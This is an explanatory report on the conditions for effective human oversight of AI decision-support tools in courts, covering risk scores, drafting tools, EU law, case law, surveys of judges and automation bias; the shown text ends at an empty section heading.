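# The conditions for effective human oversight of AI decision support in courts

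## Court AI tools and the people who review them

A judicial decision-support system is software that gives a court an output bearing on a decision that a human still makes. The output may be a score, a summary, an answer to a question or a draft ruling. Courts use such software largely to cope with heavy caseloads, on the understanding that a human, usually a judge, reviews the output and remains responsible for the result. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales took this position in its October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under which AI is to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". The reviewer is the person who receives the output and decides whether to follow it. Effective oversight means review that can detect and correct wrong or unlawful outputs, so a judge who signs a draft unread has reviewed it only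 formally.

In a loan dispute in Shenzhen, in southern China, the court's AI system recorded and analysed both parties' statements in real time while Fu Luqi, a senior judge, heard the case. The system flagged inconsistencies in the loan agreements and the interest rates. Fu could have dismissed these as trivial, but the court pursued them during the trial, and the prolonged dispute ended in a single hearing, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*. Fu said the tool helped. But flags also direct a judge's attention, and Fu had no similar prompt to look for any inconsistency the system missed.

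### Tools in order of their reach into the decision

Some court software handles only administration and transcription. Since 1 November 2025 all courts in the Indian state of Kerala have had to record witness depositions with Adalat.AI, a speech-to-text tool, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (2025). Until then the presiding judge wrote the testimony down, dictated it in open court or had a typist take it. English judges use AI to anonymise judgments. The judge writes the judgment as usual and the tool then suggests changes, as Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court, explained in a speech covered by New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026).

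Tools of this kind add nothing to the legal reasoning, but they can still do damage. A transcript that drops the word "not", for example, changes the evidence. BOOM's *Can AI comprehend the complexities of Indian courtrooms?* reports the new rule alongside the acknowledgement in the Kerala High Court's own guidelines that most AI tools produce erroneous output. However, the people in the courtroom heard the witness and can correct the record on the spot.

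Summaries influence the judge more, because the software now selects what the judge will read. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot with a tool from the company Learned Hand, which combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to the court's executive officer in LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings. The official accounts of the pilot do not fully agree. A court spokesperson said that the testing covers only motions that judges have already decided, but the contract allows tests on live cases. In Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI* (2026), the supervising civil judge, Lawrence Riff, dismissed as untrue the fear that judges are using generative AI to draft orders.

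Prediction and detection tools produce information that was not in the case file. Courts in Keqiao, a textile district in eastern China, use image tracing to compare fabric patterns with more than 103,000 registered artworks, which helps judges decide who owns a pattern and whether it is original (China Daily, *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency*, 2025). Risk scores, which US courts use in decisions on pretrial release and sentencing, are another example. Prosecutors also have such software. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) sketches a Shanghai prosecutor whose system suggests whether to detain a theft suspect and predicts the likely sentence.

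A case-specific question is one the judge asks the software about the dispute itself. "On these facts, is this producer liable?" is the question the judge has to decide, whereas "What is the law on product liability?" is a research question that a textbook could answer. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) gives the example of a South African judge who had ChatGPT reconcile car payments while the judiciary's draft policy on AI was still unfinished. This use is fairly safe because anyone with the payment records can redo the calculation, but there are no such records for checking an answer on liability.

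Of the AI tools courts use, those that draft rulings come closest to full automation. Shenzhen's courts use a large language model for this. According to *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024), the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. The court system reports that preparing a document now takes less than five minutes, down from an hour. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that each Shenzhen judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens more Chinese cities are due to receive the system. The High People's Court of Hainan province also drafts judgments with AI, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that this takes half as long as before. Brazil's National Council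 of Justice has allowed AI-written drafts since 2025, provided that the judge verifies and revises them, according to Itabira Online.

One product can appear at several points in this order. The Shenzhen system covers 85 procedures from case filing to drafting, so a court has to assess the safety of each use separately.

### How a risk score is made

A risk score is a statistical estimate that a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest. The designers begin with the records of past defendants, whose outcomes they know, and pick inputs that courts routinely record, such as age, pending charges and criminal history. They then fit a weight to each input. A common method is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

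p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Each x is an input, each b is its weight, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights that make the estimated probabilities match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely known US pretrial instrument, appears to have got the weights for its nine factors this way, with the results rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. COMPAS, a commercial rival, has little public documentation, but outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest a similar additive formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give these details in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk scores. They add that most instruments in use rely on classical statistics of this sort, and they found only one working example of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

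The formula yields a probability, but a court usually wants a category, so someone has to set a threshold. A defendant with a probability of 35% is "high risk" at a threshold of 30% and "low risk" at 40%. The threshold also fixes the balance between two kinds of error. A false positive is a defendant whom the tool labels high risk but who would have returned to court without incident. A false negative is a defendant whom the tool labels low risk but who disappears before trial. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, because data cannot settle how many people a court should detain needlessly to prevent one missed hearing.

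A reviewer should also know how well such scores predict reoffending. The percentage of correct predictions is a misleading measure. If fewer than 5 in 100 arrestees reoffend, a tool that labels everybody low risk is right more than 95% of the time but does not help the court distinguish between them. Researchers therefore prefer the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including PSA and COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools rank 64 to 73 of every 100 such pairs correctly. This is useful but far from certain. Very few studies report calibration, for example, whether about 10 in 100 people with a 10% score reoffend.

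The judge's prediction and the tool's are based on different information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X stands for the recorded inputs, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). U stands for facts about the case that the records do not capture, such as an expression of remorse. The term ε stands for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a demeanour that is a poor guide to the defendant's risk. When a judge departs from a score, it can be hard, even for the judge, to tell whether the reason was U or ε. Judges are also free to disregard the score, so it may not change their decisions at all.

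### Why the output of a text model is harder to check

Generative AI produces text such as summaries, legal answers and draft rulings, which is often harder to check against later events than a risk score. A risk score predicts an event, so if courts release the defendants, researchers can count the errors over many cases. (A detained defendant never gets the chance to prove a "high" score wrong.) For a draft ruling, there is often no later event to check. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give this as a reason for studying risk scores first, noting that the legal correctness of an opinion and the right size of a damages award are intrinsically difficult to measure. An appeal court may reverse the ruling, but many parties never appeal, and a reversal is itself a legal judgment.

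Some errors in legal text are easy to expose. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a survey of US federal judges by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), one judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Of the 11 cases in the AI version, 10 did not exist. Invented citations have also appeared in rulings, but a search of a case-law database will catch them. Tools that legal publishers build on their own databases can reduce this error, Jaitley and colleagues note, but it is harder to stop a tool from misstating what a real case held. The reviewer has to read the case to catch that. An argument left out of a summary is even harder to catch, because nothing in the summary shows that it is missing, so the reviewer has to go back to the file that the summary was meant to save them from reading.

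### Who reviews, and what they can do

Other court staff often see an AI tool's output before the judge does. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and support staff as well as judges. In Riverside County, California, the seven people with access to the Learned Hand tool are civil and probate attorneys on the court's staff. They mostly use it to draft research memos, which the judge then works from. Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), one of the country's highest courts, trains whole chambers in its AI tool Logos. The minutes of its technology committee, *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de tecnologia* (2026), list 32 completed classes.

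A judge may not know that work they receive from others contains AI output that needs review. Several judges in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues could not say whether their staff used AI. Another said they used no AI tools themselves but received research findings from a spouse who did.

An arrangement in which a reviewer must act on each output before it takes effect puts a human in the loop. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, describes judges in this position as reviewing each output and deciding whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. In practice the choices are a little wider:

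- Follow the output, for example by adopting a draft as it stands.
- Adjust it, as Shenzhen judges do when they revise the model's reasoning.
- Override it, which means deciding differently from what the tool recommended. A judge who releases a defendant with a "high" score has overridden the score.
- Ignore it and decide as if it did not exist. English judges are free to do this with the anonymisation suggestions.
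- Stop using the tool.

Someone other than the reviewer often makes the final decision about whether and how widely a court uses an AI tool. In Los Angeles, the court's leadership decides after quarterly evaluations how far the tool's use may expand. In Kerala, the High Court has made AI transcription mandatory, so a trial judge who distrusts it can correct a transcript but cannot simply go back to dictation. Overriding a tool can also mean extra work for the reviewer. According to an earlier report by The Decoder, which drew on the South China Morning Post, Chinese judges who rejected the system's advice had to issue a written statement.

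Two habits can undermine the review even when the reviewer has all these powers. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, a judge signs a draft that gives the wrong payment date although the bank statement in the file shows the right one. One Los Angeles judge feared a similar problem, that courts would take the tool's tentative decision as a reference point and then "get stuck to that initial analysis". Selective adherence is the tendency to follow the tool when it agrees with what one already believes and ignore it otherwise. For example, a judge who distrusts a defendant cites a "high" score as a reason for detention, but would have dismissed a "low" score as mere statistics. Such a judge overrides the tool quite often and may look independent, so the number of overrides alone cannot show whether the review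 is effective.

### How many judges use AI

The best current figures on judges' use of AI come from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues. In December 2025 they questioned a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in the United States, and 112 (22.3%) responded. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of them. Legal research products with built-in AI were more popular than general chatbots: 38.4% had used Westlaw's AI research tools and 28.6% had used ChatGPT.

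The judges mostly used AI for preparatory work, with 30% using it for legal research and 15.5% to review documents. Only 1.8% used it to draft documents for filing in a case, such as orders and opinions, and 4.5% used it to "inform decisions". Two judges (1.8%) ticked "make decisions". Judges reported somewhat higher use by others in chambers, with 39.8% saying that their staff used AI for legal research. The researchers think that judges are more likely to underreport staff use than to overstate it.

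With 112 responses, sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way on the survey's headline figure, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more (or less) willing to reply. Only six appeals judges replied. Although 51% of respondents said they did not use AI in their work, 15 of those judges had just reported using one of the tools. Some may have forgotten, or may not count an occasional search as use.

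No comparable sample exists for Shenzhen, where the court system is said to have used its AI in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases. That figure covers every use from filing to drafting, so it does not show how often judges relied on an AI draft. It is still far higher than the American figures, and one likely reason is that Shenzhen built the software into its ordinary case process, while federal judges in the United States mostly decide for themselves whether to use AI. California lies somewhere between the two. Of the 51 superior courts that answered reporters' records requests, roughly a dozen said they were using AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

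Preparation for reviewing AI output is uneven. Of the federal judges, 45.5% said their court administration had provided no AI training, and 15.7% were not sure. About three in four of those who recalled being offered training attended it. A third of the judges permitted chambers staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy.

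## What the law expects of a human reviewer

Judges can prepare to review AI output only if they know what the review is for, and the law gives several answers. It may require the reviewer to:

- correct errors, by noticing that an output is wrong or unlawful and changing it
- give reasons of their own, so that the ruling sets out what actually led the judge to the result
- treat the person as an individual, by hearing them and weighing facts that a score or template leaves out
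- be answerable, as a named official whose decision a party can appeal
- preserve independence, by keeping anyone outside the case from steering the outcome.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a longer list of roles, covering every field in which people work with algorithms, from cancer diagnosis to weapons. A person in a corrective role deals with errors, bias and situations that the designers did not foresee. Someone in a justificatory role gives reasons for the decision, someone in a dignitary role protects the dignity of the people it affects, and someone in an accountability role takes the liability or the blame. No role on the list corresponds to judicial independence, probably because independence matters far more in courts than in hospitals or armies.

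Some of the remaining roles require less judgment from the reviewer. A human may be there to stop the system in an emergency, slow it down, connect it with its users or simply preserve a job. In a "stand-in" role, the human's presence is proof that somebody was involved, so a judge can fill the role by signing drafts unread.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to release a man whose risk score is "high". The judge checks the inputs, finds that a pending charge belongs to someone else with the same name, and has the clerk recalculate the score, which stays just above the threshold for "high". The man's lawyer then offers hospital papers to explain the two hearings he missed. The judge does not look at them, writes "high risk of non-appearance" on the detention order and signs it. This judge has corrected an error and is answerable for the order, which the man can appeal. But the judge has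 not treated him as an individual, and the stated reason is only the tool's label. Another judge might instead ignore the score, study the hospital papers and write careful reasons, but still believe that the pending charge is the man's.

Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators seldom decide which role they want the human to fill. When policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm, they add a human to make up for it, as if the strengths of the two would add up. The article calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". But combining the two creates problems, such as automation bias, that cannot arise when a judge works alone. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the human and the machine as one system, and they use the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an "anti-example".

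### Which court tools are high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems and divides them between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For a court tool, the provider is often a company and the deployer is the court or the authority that runs it.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts (point 8(a)). Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies this by the systems' possible effect on democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial, and by the risks of bias, error and opacity.

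A tool on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also fit one of four descriptions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. A tool that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

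The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May 2026. The Commission also publishes worked examples online. Most of those in the table come from its *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, and the one on reoffending comes from its *Law Enforcement*.

| What the tool does | Status | The Commission's reason |
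|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments or their reasoning | High-risk | It interprets facts and law and applies one to the other |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk | It assists in the core judicial task |
| Estimates for a criminal court how likely someone is to reoffend | High-risk | It profiles people, so no exception applies |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt | The task is procedural or preparatory |
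| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts the draft does not address | Exempt | It improves work a human has completed |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside the category | It does not analyse or evaluate |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside the category | It organises material without drawing conclusions |
| Anonymises judgments | Outside the category | The task is administrative |

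The classification depends on a tool's purpose, so a tool that can do serious damage may still fall outside it. The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights but excludes transcription, though it says this could change if the software also summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments. Its treatment of chronologies is more debatable, because software that selects events for a timeline can leave out an important one, and a judge may find that omission as hard to notice as a missing argument in a summary.

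Two of the examples make the exceptions harder to exploit. In the first, a system for repetitive cases extracts facts, finds similar decisions and proposes text for the ruling. The Commission assesses these functions together, so a supplier cannot gain an exemption by dividing a drafting tool into parts that look harmless. In the second, software sorts claims and also recommends whether a claim is admissible. This software loses its exemption even if court staff later review the recommendation, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself lower the classification.

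General chatbots are harder to classify because the Act looks to the use a provider intends, and a chatbot's provider may never have intended it for judges. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether a judge who types in a single question about a case has changed the chatbot's purpose in this way.

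### What providers and courts must do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4, in the text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a judge with a drafting tool, the list means roughly the following:

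- Understand the tool's capacities and limits and watch for malfunctions, for example by knowing that it handles tenancy law well and insolvency law badly.
- Remain aware that automation bias is possible.
- Interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a passage is a quotation from the file or the model's paraphrase.
- Decide not to use the tool in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
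- Interrupt the tool through a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The stop button makes more sense for a moving machine than for a draft judgment, which has no effect until a judge signs it. For judges, the freedom not to use the tool matters more. A court that made a drafting tool compulsory, as Kerala has done with transcription, could find it hard to reconcile that rule with this freedom.

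All five items describe abilities, so a provider can comply by giving the judge those abilities, even if the judge never overrides anything. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act has no such rule for draft judgments, and it allows exceptions to the biometric rule for policing, migration and border control.

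The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the court's own duties as a deployer. It must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Judges already have authority over their own cases. Support is the more demanding requirement, and Article 26 does not define it. For a judge, it could plausibly mean time to read the file, a clerk who checks citations and somebody to call when the software behaves oddly. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so two courts could interpret the requirement very differently.

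Article 26 also requires a court to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The court must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. These rules help defendants challenge a ruling, but defendants still have to find out what went wrong themselves.

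### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to court tools. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amendment is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

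A system already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The preamble extends this grace period to further units of the same type and model. A court could therefore start using a drafting tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and have until August 2030 to meet the oversight requirements.

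The Omnibus also weakened a training duty that already applies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but not to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The stricter requirement in Article 26, that people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training, remains but will not apply until the later dates. Until then, a European court that offers its judges a reasonable course probably meets the Act's training requirements, even if the judges do not learn to find errors.

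### Why a breach is hard to prove

Article 14 of the AI Act appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names automation bias, the only one mentioned in the Act. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the provider must deliver the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of this bias. The deployer must choose suitable overseers and support them, but has no express duty concerning the bias itself.

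Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. The bias occurs where people use the system, and psychological research traces it to individual, motivational and organisational factors as well as to design. A software company can add a warning to the screen, but it cannot reduce a judge's caseload or change what the court rewards, which are matters for the deployer.

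The duty also covers only awareness. A judge who knows that people over-rely on drafts can still over-rely on one at the end of a long day. The provider may then have complied fully even though the review failed.

Proving that the bias occurred is also difficult. Suppose an AI draft awards an injured cyclist €8,000, the judge signs it, and the cyclist believes the judge deferred to the machine. The cyclist would have to show that €8,000 was wrong, that the judge had evidence of this, and that the judge followed the draft because of undue trust in it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many such decisions the true, unbiased outcome is difficult and perhaps impossible to identify. Two careful judges might award €7,000 and €10,000 for the same injury without either making a mistake.

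The system's logs could help establish whether a judge trusted its draft too much. If the judge approved the draft 40 seconds after opening it, that would suggest so, although the judge may have studied the file beforehand. The logs may also be gone before an appeal ends, because Article 26 requires a court to keep them for only six months and appeals can take longer.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's harmonised standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias. These standards are technical specifications, and the Act presumes that a system that conforms to them meets the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, records only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Providers therefore have little official detail on how to enable "awareness".

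### When a score counts as the decision

The AI Act assumes that a human makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers cases where no human does. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by legislation. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

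An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every output. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, which estimated how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

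The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how the score was produced, while SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to give her one.

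By analogy, a risk score could count as the decision when a judge relies on it heavily enough. This is an inference, since the ruling concerned credit. Criminal cases usually fall under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive has a similar rule on automated decisions.

The court in SCHUFA did not set a percentage for "draws strongly". Suppose a judge detains 97 of 100 defendants with a "high" score. The judge may be deferring to the score, or may have read all 100 files and agreed with it 97 times. Guidelines that European data protection authorities issued in 2018, before SCHUFA, partly address this problem. They require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Because these criteria concern how the reviewer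 works, the agreement rate alone cannot show whether they are met.

### An independent tribunal with its own reasons

Litigants can demand more from a court than a human decision. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law", and Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar guarantee. To assess independence, the European Court of Human Rights considers how judges are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether the court appears independent.

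Judges can also face pressure from within their own court. In *Parlov-Tkalčić v. Croatia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that judges must be free from directives or pressure from colleagues, including court presidents with administrative powers. A court president who asked judges to justify every departure from an AI recommendation could come close to breaching this requirement. The reported Chinese practice of requiring a written statement from judges who reject the system's advice is an example of such a demand. A duty to explain every decision, whether or not it agrees with the tool, would be easier to defend.

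Software suppliers can influence a case less visibly, by setting the threshold between "low" and "high" risk. That threshold is a policy choice. If the supplier keeps it secret, the judge applies a policy that no legislature or court has approved. A judge who is free to override every score may still be unable to see that policy.

Article 6 also obliges courts to give reasons. They need not answer every argument in detail, but they must address any that might decide the case. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a landlord sued to evict a tenant, who argued among other things that the claim was out of time. The appeal court ruled for the landlord without addressing that argument, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. An AI summary that omits such an argument could lead a conscientious judge into the same violation, because the judge would not know about it.

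Judicial independence also limits outside checks. Article 74 of the AI Act bars the authorities that supervise AI products from affecting the independence of judges or interfering when judges act in their judicial capacity. An inspector can therefore examine the software but can hardly question a judge about why a particular draft seemed convincing, so much of the checking falls to appeal courts and the judiciary itself.

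### Wisconsin, Colombia, and England and Wales

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of risk scores at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis denied prosecutors' claim that he took part in a drive-by shooting, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not check the tool's secret formula, that a score based on group data denied him an individualised sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account.

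The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings:

- the company's trade secrets prevent disclosure of how the tool weighs its factors
- the scores rest on group data
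- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- its developers designed it for other purposes than sentencing.

These conditions concern individual treatment and reason-giving more than error correction. A judge warned that the tool may overrate the risk posed by minority defendants cannot tell from the warning whether it has done so in a particular case. Researchers have since tested whether such warnings change decisions. The sentencing judge in *Loomis* said that the scores had corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without them. That may be true, but a judge prone to selective adherence could sincerely say the same.

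In its ruling on generative AI (T-323 of 2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court held that judges may use AI for support, but that it may not replace their own reasoning when they interpret the facts, assess the evidence and justify the outcome. They must also disclose its use and verify what it produces. The case concerned an autistic child whose family wanted the health insurer to cover his treatment. A judge in Cartagena upheld an earlier decision in the child's favour, in a judgment that quoted ChatGPT's answers to questions about the case. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting the tool. It ordered the council that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which followed in December 2024.

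The Colombian approach makes the order of work legally important. In Shenzhen the judge also decides first, but the model then drafts the reasoning. That sequence protects the outcome from the tool's influence better than it protects the reasons, and it would fit poorly with T-323 unless the judge thoroughly rewrote the draft. The order is also hard to verify, because a party who reads a judgment usually has only the judge's word that they decided before using the chatbot.

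The October 2026 position statement of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary is the judges' own policy for England and Wales. It requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work", as quoted in Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026). The judge remains fully accountable. The statement continues the approach of the judiciary's 2025 guidance. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025), Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, welcomed that guidance for reinforcing judges' personal responsibility for all material produced in their name.

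On paper, this rule is more demanding than the one in *Loomis* because it covers every output and requires verification as well as caution. If applied literally, it could remove much of the benefit of some tools. A judge can verify an anonymised judgment by comparing it with the original, but fully checking a summary means reading the file. The judiciary's pilots tested how much human checking the tools require.

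The statement also assigns some of the oversight to the judiciary as an institution. Scottish Legal News' *England* describes a central steering group, chaired by the lead AI judge, that must assess the legal, ethical, operational and security issues before approving a new tool or use. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have no web access. AI may not determine outcomes or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Because a judge chairs the group, its decisions are less likely to threaten judicial independence than if a ministry or supplier made them alone.

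### How good the review must be

None of these texts sets a standard a court could use to test its reviewers. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but does not specify what share of errors they should find. *Loomis* requires independent factors but provides no way to check that they were independent, and the English duty to verify does not specify how thorough the check must be.

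Error correction, at least, could be measured by counting the errors that reviewers fix and the ones they introduce. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 AI drafts contain a serious error. If reviewers find and correct 30 of these, their detection rate is 60% and 20 defective drafts remain. If they also wrongly change 2% of the 950 sound drafts, they add 19 errors, which leaves 39 defective rulings, compared with 50 without review. At 4%, they would add 38 errors and leave 58 defective rulings, so the review would have made matters worse.

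In general, if e is the share of drafts with errors, d the detection rate and w the share of sound drafts that reviewers spoil, review reduces the number of errors only when:

d × e > w × (1 − e)

This condition is harder to meet with a better tool, because the reviewer has fewer errors to find and more sound drafts to spoil. To estimate d and w, a court would need drafts whose errors it already knew. It could plant errors in the files of closed cases and give them to judges who had not seen them. Invented citations and wrong dates would be easy to score. Experts might disagree about a damages award or the reading of a precedent, so the court would first have to decide whose answer counted as correct.

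The other expectations need different evidence. A court could check whether judges' reasons are their own by asking them to note a provisional view before they open the draft, then comparing it with the final ruling. It could also ask litigants whether the judge listened to them. A judge might do well at catching planted errors but badly on both of these measures, and the law does not specify how to weigh these results against each other.

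## The view that a well-supported judge can oversee the tool

Judges often fail to review a tool's output properly for reasons that a court could fix. A judge may sign a bad draft because the schedule left no time to read the file, or misread a risk score because nobody explained what it measures. One view is that poor human review mostly results from poor support, so courts should keep the judge in charge of the tool and provide whatever support is missing.

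In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They set four conditions for an effective reviewer, each of them necessary and all of them together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

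According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. This is awkward for courts that hold judges fully accountable for the AI output they use, as the judiciary of England and Wales does. If a court gives a judge no time and no explanation of the tool, the judge is not fully morally responsible for the error that follows. Sterz and colleagues warn against equating their definition with legal responsibility, so the judge could still be accountable in law.

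The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the four conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Several of the paper's real examples come close to showing what happens when only one condition is missing.

### Power to change the outcome

A reviewer has causal power if they can "establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". A judge has it only if departing from the tool's output changes what happens to the parties. Suppose a judge studies a defendant's file, sees that his "high" score is a mistake and wants to release him, but a statute bars release for anyone with a "high" score. The judge has the knowledge, attention and will to correct the mistake, but lacks the causal power. Sterz and colleagues also do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that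 does not work, as causal power.

In 2020 Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

A lack of power may also weaken the other conditions. In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw themselves as less of a cause of a crash. This does not show that they noticed fewer errors, but a judge whose objections never change anything has little reason to study the output closely.

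### Access to the relevant information

Epistemic access means that the reviewer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They must know enough to recognise a risk and to see which action would reduce it, but they do not have to understand every line of code.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into three requirements: the information must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and the reviewer must interpret it correctly. Suppose a risk report lists 12 earlier arrests for a defendant who has had two. The judge needs the police record, must spot the discrepancy, and must know whether ten fewer arrests would change the score. A court can help with each requirement, for example by attaching the record to the report, displaying the two side by side and training judges in how the score works, but training alone would not help a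 judge who never receives the record.

Courts in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence against an intimate partner. It was built for the police and only assists judges, who presumably can disagree with it. Yet the EDPS reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its output, were unsure how to use the scores in their decisions, and sometimes followed them uncritically.

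### Control over one's own conduct

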